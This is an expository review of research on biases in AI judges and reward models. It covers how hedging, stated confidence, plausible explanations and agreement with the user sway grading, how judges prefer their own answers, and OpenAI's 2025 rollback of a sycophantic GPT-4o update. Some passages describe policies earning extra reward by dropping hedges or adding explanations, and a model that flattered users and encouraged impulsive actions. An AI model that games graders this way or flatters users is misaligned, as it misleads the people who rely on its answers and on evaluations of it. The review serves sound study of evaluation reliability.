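*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, apparently the first systematic test of how expressions of certainty and doubt affect LLM judges. The test used 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing had given to factual questions and that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added a phrase of certainty, such as "I am confident that", or of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". The phrases came from the 20 of each kind that language models use most often, and human annotators checked that the edited answers read naturally and still deserved the same mark. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and judged that version correct or incorrect.

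The table gives the results for the answers that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Confident | Hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
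| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers when they were hedged, even though the prompt included the reference answer. Most judges also rejected more of the wrong answers when those were hedged, so hedging made them stricter overall. Confident phrases had a smaller, usually negative effect. For most judges, grading was most lenient when the answer had no marker, perhaps because people who are sure of a fact rarely say that they are sure.

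The researchers concluded that larger models are less sensitive to these phrases. The two Llama models fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o lost 19 points on hedged right answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5. The conclusion fits the results better in EMBER's other task, where the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. In one example, the right answer gives 53 as the first prime number after 50 but is worded as unsure, and the wrong answer gives 51 "with a high degree of certainty". Hedging only the right answer lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 77.3% to 58.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o.

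The wording barely affected people. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 of the factual answers with the reference in view. They were 87.3% accurate on plain and confident answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. The sample was small and the task easy, but the contrast with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o is large.

The effect can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time. Few real models would hedge so consistently, but training a model to admit doubt could by itself lower its win rate.

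### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to confidence stated as a number instead of a phrase. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number. This held for both the good and the bad answers in the original pairs. When the bad answer had a high number and the good answer had a low one, the models chose the bad answer much more often than without the numbers.

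Leng and colleagues suggest that this preference helps explain why trained language models overstate their confidence. They asked models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Before training on human preferences, the models used a wide range of ratings. Afterwards, most ratings were near the top of the scale.

The link is plausible, but it must involve more than a reward for writing "9", because calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, also got worse in a standard training run whose prompts never included a request for a rating. The policy may have learned to be more assertive in general and carried this over to its ratings.

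They tried two corrections. The simpler one changes the reward during training and leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what is left, and then adjusts the score:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score without the rating, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 earns a reward of 2.8 if the policy stated a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 if it stated 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1, so the policy gains by stating low confidence in poor answers.

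The other correction retrains the reward model to prefer the high rating on the better answer of each pair and the low rating on the worse one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama model trained with this reward model had a calibration error 6.4 points lower and an accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained in the standard way. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

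Both corrections rely on annotator preferences or reward-model scores instead of checking whether answers are correct. If a reward model gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy learns to be confident in it. The formula is also linear in $s$, so the policy gets the most reward by claiming complete confidence when it expects an above-average score and none when it expects a below-average one, even if an accurate confidence would be 60%.

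More recent reward models still penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues tested five of them, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. Accuracy at choosing the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models also preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, the reverse of the proposed order.

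This error was fairly easy to reduce. A reward model converts each answer into a vector of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and calculates its score from that vector. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors for hedged answers and for flat ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1 that represents hedging. They then removed that component from every answer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

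After this change, the reward models scored unhedged wording higher on questions where they ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where they ranked them incorrectly. This suggests that their scores contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The same method was less dependable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer to each question and noted which label the reward model scored highest. They measured how well that label correlated with whether the model had ranked the right answer above the wrong ones. Before correction, the correlation was no higher than 0.35 in any of the five models. Removing the confidence directions raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to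 0.13 in another, where the preference for "high" had apparently contained useful information. A weaker correction avoided that loss.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that selects which surface traits to correct for each new set of answers. The traits it can select include confidence, length and agreement. One test uses Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the choice people made. Before correction, four of the five reward models agreed with people on 20% to 36% of these pairs, and the fifth on 51%. Combining several corrections raised average agreement with people by 18 points. The test doesn't isolate confidence, but it shows that surface traits can still outweigh whatever else a reward model has learned about quality.

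Evidence on recent prompted judges is less specific. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several biases. The five judges in EMBER all date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

### When a hedge is evidence

A judge's preference for confident wording can be reasonable, because people and models often hedge when they are unsure, and unsure answers are wrong more often. If a model's unhedged answers were right 80% of the time and its hedged answers 50% of the time, a judge that couldn't check the claim would do well to prefer the unhedged ones.

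The experiments above rule out part of this reply. EMBER and Fein and colleagues put the same kinds of phrase into right and wrong answers, and Leng and colleagues chose their ratings at random, so the wording did not indicate which answer was right. EMBER's judges also had a reference answer, so they did not need an indirect clue. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher design, in which the wrong answer is assertive and the right one is tentative, so a judge that relies on tone is misled every time.

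These designs don't show that tone is useless as evidence in ordinary text, because a judge may have learned a real pattern and applied it in a test where the researchers had removed or reversed it. The pattern becomes much less useful in training, though, because a policy that is rewarded more for flat wording can drop every hedge without learning anything else. If half of the model's answers in the example above were hedged, it was right 65% of the time overall. Once it drops the hedges, its flat answers will be right 65% of the time instead of 80%.

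Job interviews are a harder case because there is no answer key and an employer may care about how a candidate speaks. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 interview questions, each with a hedged answer and a confident answer that had the same content. The hedges, such as "I think" and "it seems", were not meant to suggest ignorance. Seven language models, including Phi-4 and Command R+, scored the answers on a five-point rubric in simulated ten-question interviews, then decided whether the candidate should advance.

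Every model scored hedged answers lower than confident ones. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, about 20% below the confident average of 3.276. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is close to the gap as a share of the hedged average.) Candidates with hedged answers were also less likely to advance.

The models' written reasons rarely included tone as an explanation for the difference. The most common criticism was a lack of detail, which appeared in 60 of 66 assessments of hedged candidates and 53 of 66 assessments of confident ones, although the answers were supposed to contain the same detail. A reader would probably conclude from those reasons that the hedged candidates knew less.

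The strength of this evidence depends on how well the researchers matched the content of the answers. They checked the pairs by hand, but the paper describes the answers as GPT-4o rewrites in one place and as human-written in another. If the match is good, a difference in knowledge can't explain the result, but it could still be reasonable to treat a confident manner as part of being a good candidate. Rewarding confidence is much harder to defend when graders assess a medical or legal claim, because tone has no bearing on whether the claim is true and they have to judge substance separately from style.

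### Plausible explanations

An answer can also sound more credible because it comes with reasons. Explanations ought to help a judge, since a false step in one can expose a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in October 2026 on 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. The 180 questions involved medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there, and 96 of the proposed answers were wrong. For each proposed answer, the researchers changed only the explanation.

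The judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation. Adding a short justification reduced this to 29.7%, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 28.6%. Arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques were no more persuasive than the short justification, with a rejection rate of 29.9%. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

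Judges could accept more wrong answers because they have become more lenient or because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A more lenient judge is like an examiner who lowers the pass mark from 50 to 40. More weak scripts pass, but so do more good ones, and the examiner can still tell them apart as well as before. If the examiner's marks stop tracking quality, more weak scripts pass and more good ones fail.

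Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two. Let $W$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and $R$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(W) + z(R)\right]$$

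The ability to tell right from wrong is $d'$, and a judge that guesses has a $d'$ of 0. The strictness of the judge is $c$, and it falls when the judge becomes more lenient. The average rates for the 14 judges give these values:

| | No explanation | Short justification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected ($W$) | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected ($R$) | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Ability to tell them apart ($d'$) | 0.54 | 0.61 |
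| Strictness ($c$) | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Strictness fell sharply and $d'$ hardly changed, so the judges became more lenient, but the explanations did not clearly help them find errors. Cai and colleagues got nearly the same result when they calculated both measures for each judge separately. The average fall in strictness was clear, and the change in $d'$ was too small to distinguish from zero.

Overall accuracy barely reflected the change, falling by less than two points, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But leniency distorts benchmark scores. At the rates in the table, a model that is right 30% of the time would have 63% of its answers accepted without explanations and 75% with them. In training, a policy could earn the extra reward by adding an explanation to every answer, right or wrong.

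The same calculation on EMBER shows that hedging in GPT-4's answers made GPT-4o a much stricter judge and lowered its $d'$ from 2.4 to 1.8. Hedging in New Bing's answers also made GPT-4o stricter, but its $d'$ stayed at about 2.2. So wording mainly moves a judge's threshold, though it can also reduce the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Judges became more lenient only when an explanation supported the particular answer, so extra text alone doesn't explain the leniency. Generic explanations that didn't address the question made judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. The judges' own knowledge only partly protected them. On an easier set of 70 questions, they could answer 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

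Two of the most recent judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were present. But GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, so its resistance may not be general. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves before judging, helped on average. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point, so a developer would have to test it on each judge.

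### Agreement with the user and the GPT-4o update

A checker can also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested for it in their five reward models, using only questions each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

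Removing a single direction worked for hedging but not for agreement. When it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or made something else worse. This makes sense if agreement and correctness overlap in what the reward model has learned, since users are often right.

Human annotators probably contribute to the bias toward agreeable answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators reward sycophantic answers, and that a match with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people will prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers to a similar degree. A reward model that imitated people perfectly would therefore still favour agreeable answers.

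OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

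Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased sycophancy further. OpenAI published no weights or measurements showing how much each change contributed. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

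The tests before launch did not stop the update. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

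The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured much the same thing. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures their approval.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

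## Models grading their own answers

A language model judge grades its own answers when a developer enters a strong model in a benchmark and also uses it as the grader, or trains a model on those of its own answers that it approved. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate output from itself or its model family above what the quality warrants. It is harder to measure than a preference for length or confident wording, because a researcher can add a hedge to an answer without changing the claim, but can't change which model wrote the answer without replacing it.

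### Better answers and lenient judges

Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 and another model's answers 7.1. The 1.1-point gap does not by itself establish self-preference, because the judge's answers may be better. Developers tend to pick strong models as judges, and these models tend to write better answers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compare the judge's scores with gold judgments, which stand in for each answer's true quality. They measure bias as the judge's score for its own answers minus the gold score for those answers. If the gold score in the example were also 8.2, the judge would show no bias.

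If the gold score for the judge's own answers were 7.4, the judge would have overrated itself by 0.8 points, but it might overrate everyone. Its scores for the other model's answers help distinguish general leniency from self-preference. If the gold score for those answers is 6.3, the judge overrated them by 0.8 too, so it is lenient but has no self-preference. If their gold score is 7.0, the judge overrated them by only 0.1, and most of the 0.8 looks like self-preference.

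The gold judgments came from a majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the same panel and found a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 between its members, so the models fairly often disagree about the "true" quality.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Tasks with an exact checker don't need a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems from MATH-500, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short programming tasks from MBPP+. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one of the two answers was right, a judge's choice of its own answer counted as legitimate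 self-preference if that answer was right and harmful self-preference if it was wrong.

When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH-500, that answer was the right one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. In such cases, models that were better at the task were generally more likely to choose their own answer.

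These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is right on 95 of 100 questions and the other model's is right on the remaining 5. If the judge chooses its own answer on 90 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 96% of its self-preference is legitimate and its harmful rate is 80%. The 5 questions matter most if the judge is meant to catch its own mistakes, because they are the only ones where a check could have improved the outcome.

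Even a harmful rate of 86% doesn't prove that authorship had any effect, because a judge that chose its own wrong answer might have chosen the same answer if another model had written it.

### The overestimation ratio

Pombal and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing a judge's mistakes about itself with its mistakes about others. Their judges were rubric graders. Let $O(J, G)$ be the share of the criteria failed by model $G$ that judge $J$ marks as met, which is the judge's false-positive rate on that model's output. The ratio is

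$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J, J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} O(J, G)}$$

where $S_J$ is the set of models outside the judge's own family. The numerator is the judge's false-positive rate on its own output, and the denominator is its average rate on the output of unrelated models. A lenient judge has a high rate in both places, so leniency largely cancels out. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To measure family preference, they replace the numerator with the judge's average rate on its relatives' output, leaving out its own.

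Twelve models both wrote and judged answers on two benchmarks with objective criteria. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the criteria were 5,685 unit tests for 177 problems, and the judge had to decide whether a program passed each test.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was based on only 32 failed instructions, of which it wrongly marked seven as passed, and the confidence interval was 0.48 to 2.53. The differences on LiveCodeBench were much larger. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two false-positive rates.

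| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 15.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 points |
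| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.4 points |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1.3 points |

### Small denominators and large ratios

A ratio can be large because the numerator is large or because the denominator is small. If one judge passes 40% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures, while a second passes 10% of its own and 1% of others', their ratios are 2 and 10, even though the second judge is stricter with every model, including itself. The second judge's ratio is also more sensitive to small changes. If it passed 2% of other models' failures instead of 1%, its ratio would drop from 10 to 5. The same one-point increase would lower the first judge's ratio only from 2 to 1.9.

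GPT-5 and Claude Haiku both passed 38.0% of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is almost twelve times as high because it made so few mistakes when grading unrelated models. Measured by the difference in rates, GPT-5 still has the largest self-preference, at 36.1 points, but its lead is much smaller. Llama 4 Maverick comes second by the difference, although it looks nearly unbiased by the ratio.

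GPT-5 could have this ratio and still be 97% accurate because its own failures were a small part of what it judged. It assessed about 68,000 program-test pairs, and only 128 were failures of its own that it wrongly passed. Those 128 mistakes alone would raise its measured pass rate from about 94% to 96%.

The same error rates would do more harm on problems that GPT-5 often gets wrong. Suppose half of the results it checks are correct, and it accepts 98% of those. If it also accepts 1.9% of the incorrect results, as it did for unrelated models' programs, 98% of the results it accepts are correct. If it instead accepts 38% of the incorrect results, as it did for its own programs, 72% of the results it accepts are correct. A developer who tested GPT-5 as a judge only on other models' programs would expect 98% of accepted results to be correct, but would get 72% when it graded its own.

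The confidence interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. It treats the 337 tests that GPT-5 failed as independent, but each problem has about 32 tests and a single bug can make many of them fail.

Mistakes by models that program well may also be harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failures came from programs on which the twelve judges averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest at programming in the group. Pombal and colleagues therefore recalculated the ratio within bands of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two bands between 50% and 70% accuracy and 7 in the next band. It was zero in the easiest band, which held about a fifth of GPT-5's failures. Difficulty explains some of the ratio of 20, but apparently not most of it.

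### Self-preference on HealthBench

HealthBench has no exact checker for its medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models instead. These were the largest from each family, with gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-5. For each judge and each model, they subtracted the panel's score from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all twelve models. The result measures how much a judge favours a particular model, apart from the judge's general leniency.

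Of the judges, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, skewed scores the most in its own favour, by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. It also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. Together, the two errors would have erased nearly all of the 23.5-point lead that the panel had given GPT-5 over Gemma 3 4B. However, few developers would choose such a small model to grade a medical benchmark, and its verdicts matched the panel's on only 71% of criteria.

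GPT-5 is a more realistic choice of judge, and it favoured itself by 4.6 points. That wouldn't have changed its rank here, because it already led by 8 points, but it could change the ranking when scores are closer. The other ten judges ranged from 2.1 points against themselves to 2.6 points in their own favour, and five of the twelve marked themselves down. So self-preference on HealthBench is large for a couple of judges and small or absent for the rest.

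Some of GPT-5's 4.6 points may not be bias. Both Claude judges also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did, by 1.9 and 1.0 points, and there is no obvious reason for them to favour it. Where GPT-5 disagrees with a panel of mostly weaker models, it may sometimes be right. But the panel includes gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, which may hide some of the bias. Removing that model raised GPT-5's overestimation ratio on HealthBench from 1.54 to 1.67. Only expert verdicts could settle which effect is larger, and physicians also disagree about these criteria.

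Judges' tendency to overrate their own answers also varied with the type of criterion, according to a regression that Pombal and colleagues fitted to about 212,000 verdicts. When the answer was the judge's own, the odds of overrating rose by an extra factor of about 2.2 for criteria on emergency referrals and 2.1 for those on global health. The estimate for communication was 6.5, but it was very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 38. Negative criteria, which subtract points when met, raised the odds by only 8%. The analysis averages over all the judges, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was biased on the same topics.

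### Errors on questions the judge cannot answer

Roytburg and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called self-preference has nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Suppose a judge calculates that six people can be seated around a circular table in 720 ways, when the correct number is 120. Asked to choose between its own answer and another model's answer of 120, it will probably choose 720, but it would probably do the same if a third model had written 720. Harmful self-preference is by definition measured on questions the judge got wrong, where its verdicts are least reliable.

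Their baseline keeps the question and replaces the judge's answer. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. They then find a third model whose answer was also worse than the reference, and have the judge compare that answer with the reference. The measure of self-preference for the question is

$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the third model's worse answer})$$

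If several other models also gave worse answers, the second probability is an average over all of them. A judge that is merely confused by the question should have a $\Delta$ near zero.

The baseline removed most of the effect. These are some of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | $\Delta$ |
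|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, MBPP+ | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 points |

Gemma 2 27B seemed to have a strong self-preference on MMLU, but it chose other models' wrong answers almost as often as its own. The correction also changed which judges looked worst. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower uncorrected rates on MBPP+ but the highest $\Delta$ of any judge.

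The baseline is most convincing when an exact checker has marked both answers wrong. On open-ended tasks, two answers can both be worse than the reference while one is much better than the other. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it chose other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than its own. It may have chosen them because they were better, in which case the baseline would hide some real self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reply that the replacement models' overall win rates correlated strongly with the judges' (0.85), but this doesn't guarantee a good match on any single question.

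### What the 89.6% figure means

The conference's page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the main result in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, 51% of the examples in earlier findings remain statistically significant, and these cover 89.6% of the total self-preference. According to the lay summary, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

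The tables in the paper support neither use of 89.6%. The figure is the average percentage by which measured self-preference fell once the researchers subtracted the baseline, taken over the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the two news-summary datasets. Over all 54 combinations, the average is 93.5%. The body of the paper uses 89.6% in this sense, attributing that share of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. After the correction, 28 of the 54 combinations (52%) still show significant self-preference, so it can't be absent in 89.6% of them.

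Averaging percentage drops can understate the self-preference that remains in the judges that matter most. Llama 3.2 3B's fall from 30.6 to −5.1 on MATH-500 is a 117% drop, which offsets smaller drops elsewhere in the average. Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference on MMLU fell by 64%, but it still chose its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

The count of significant results can understate self-preference because some samples were very small. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B had a $\Delta$ of 9.4 points but narrowly missed significance with only 29 questions. For some judges, then, the lack of a significant result doesn't show that self-preference is absent.

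### Applying the objection to GPT-5

The same objection applies to the ratio of 20. Its numerator comes entirely from tests that GPT-5's programs failed, while its denominator comes from other models' failures, many of them on problems that GPT-5 had solved. GPT-5 would be better at finding the other models' errors even if authorship had no effect.

Pombal and colleagues largely remove this difference by comparing only tests that GPT-5 and one other model both failed. On the 209 tests that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own program as Claude's (interval 3.1 to 12.8). On the 247 tests that GPT-5 and Qwen 3 235B both failed, it was 12.3 times as likely to pass its own program as Qwen's (interval 6.5 to 39). Both intervals are wide but well above 1.

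However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem, its program will follow that misreading, and its verdict may repeat the error. Claude's program may contain an unrelated bug that GPT-5 can easily detect. A stricter comparison would require both programs to have the same mistake.

Roytburg and colleagues ran a test of this kind on older models, keeping only replacement answers that had the same wrong final answer as the judge's, so that only the reasoning and wording differed. Across the mathematics, MMLU and programming tasks, eight of the eleven judges no longer preferred their own version on average. The other three still did, by 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, each more than three standard errors above zero. These three are among the four largest judges tested, and the fourth is Llama 3.1 70B.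 Since the final answers were the same, something about the text itself must have affected the three judges' verdicts.

### Self-recognition and familiarity

One proposed mechanism for self-preference is self-recognition, in which the judge detects that a text is its own and favours it for that reason. If this is right, self-preference should appear only when the judge attributes an answer to itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

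Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then grouped the judges' own answers by whether the judge had recognised them. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The corresponding ratios were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval. This fits the prediction, at least for code, but it doesn't show that recognition caused the favourable verdicts. A judge may be more likely both to claim and to pass an answer that it finds convincing.

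The second mechanism is familiarity. A judge may favour text that it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the most predictable of all. Researchers measure this with perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each token $w_t$ given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Familiarity predicts that self-preference should vanish when a judge's own answers and other models' answers have the same perplexity.

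Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, about what we would expect if familiarity explained the results. But on LiveCodeBench it was 1.48, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.61. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable results. Familiarity may contribute, but it doesn't fully explain the results for code.

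How much a judge favours other models in its family offers another way to compare the two explanations. If the bias depends on the judge identifying its own text exactly, it should favour related models less than itself, whereas a preference for familiar style should extend almost equally to models with similar training. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Haiku's ratio was 1.71 for itself and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet, and Sonnet's was 1.78 for itself and 1.62 for Haiku. These results fit familiarity better, but related models may also make similar mistakes, which would have the same effect.

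The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. gpt-oss-120b's ratio was higher for GPT-5's failures (9.0) than for its own (6.0), perhaps because GPT-5's mistakes are subtler. GPT-5's family ratio is 11.9 in one of the paper's tables, but a separate comparison with gpt-oss-120b implies a value below 4, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The ratio also rose with program length, from 0.90 in the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.3 in the longest quarter. Longer programs are probably harder to check, so any of these mechanisms could have more effect on the verdict.

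### Panels and reasoning as remedies

A panel of judges from different model families limits how much each judge influences the verdict on its own answers. When five judges, including GPT-5, decided by majority vote, the ratio on LiveCodeBench fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the reduction was not statistically significant for any individual judge.

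The remaining 4.2 is probably not all self-preference, since GPT-5 had only one vote in five. The other judges also seem to have found GPT-5's mistakes harder to spot than other models'. The judges also share some blind spots, which voting can't correct. On criteria that every model had failed, where the right verdict was always "not met", their verdicts still agreed more often than expected by chance.

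Pombal and colleagues say panels help mainly because they include accurate judges, but the regression they cite doesn't test this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's own ratio. That average is higher when the members are more accurate, which may be another effect of small denominators, since accurate judges make fewer mistakes about other models.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference on mathematics and MMLU, and that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning did best. But a judge that reasons its way to the right answer stops choosing other models' wrong answers as well as its own, so the uncorrected rate of harmful self-preference would fall even if the judge's preference for its own text stayed the same.

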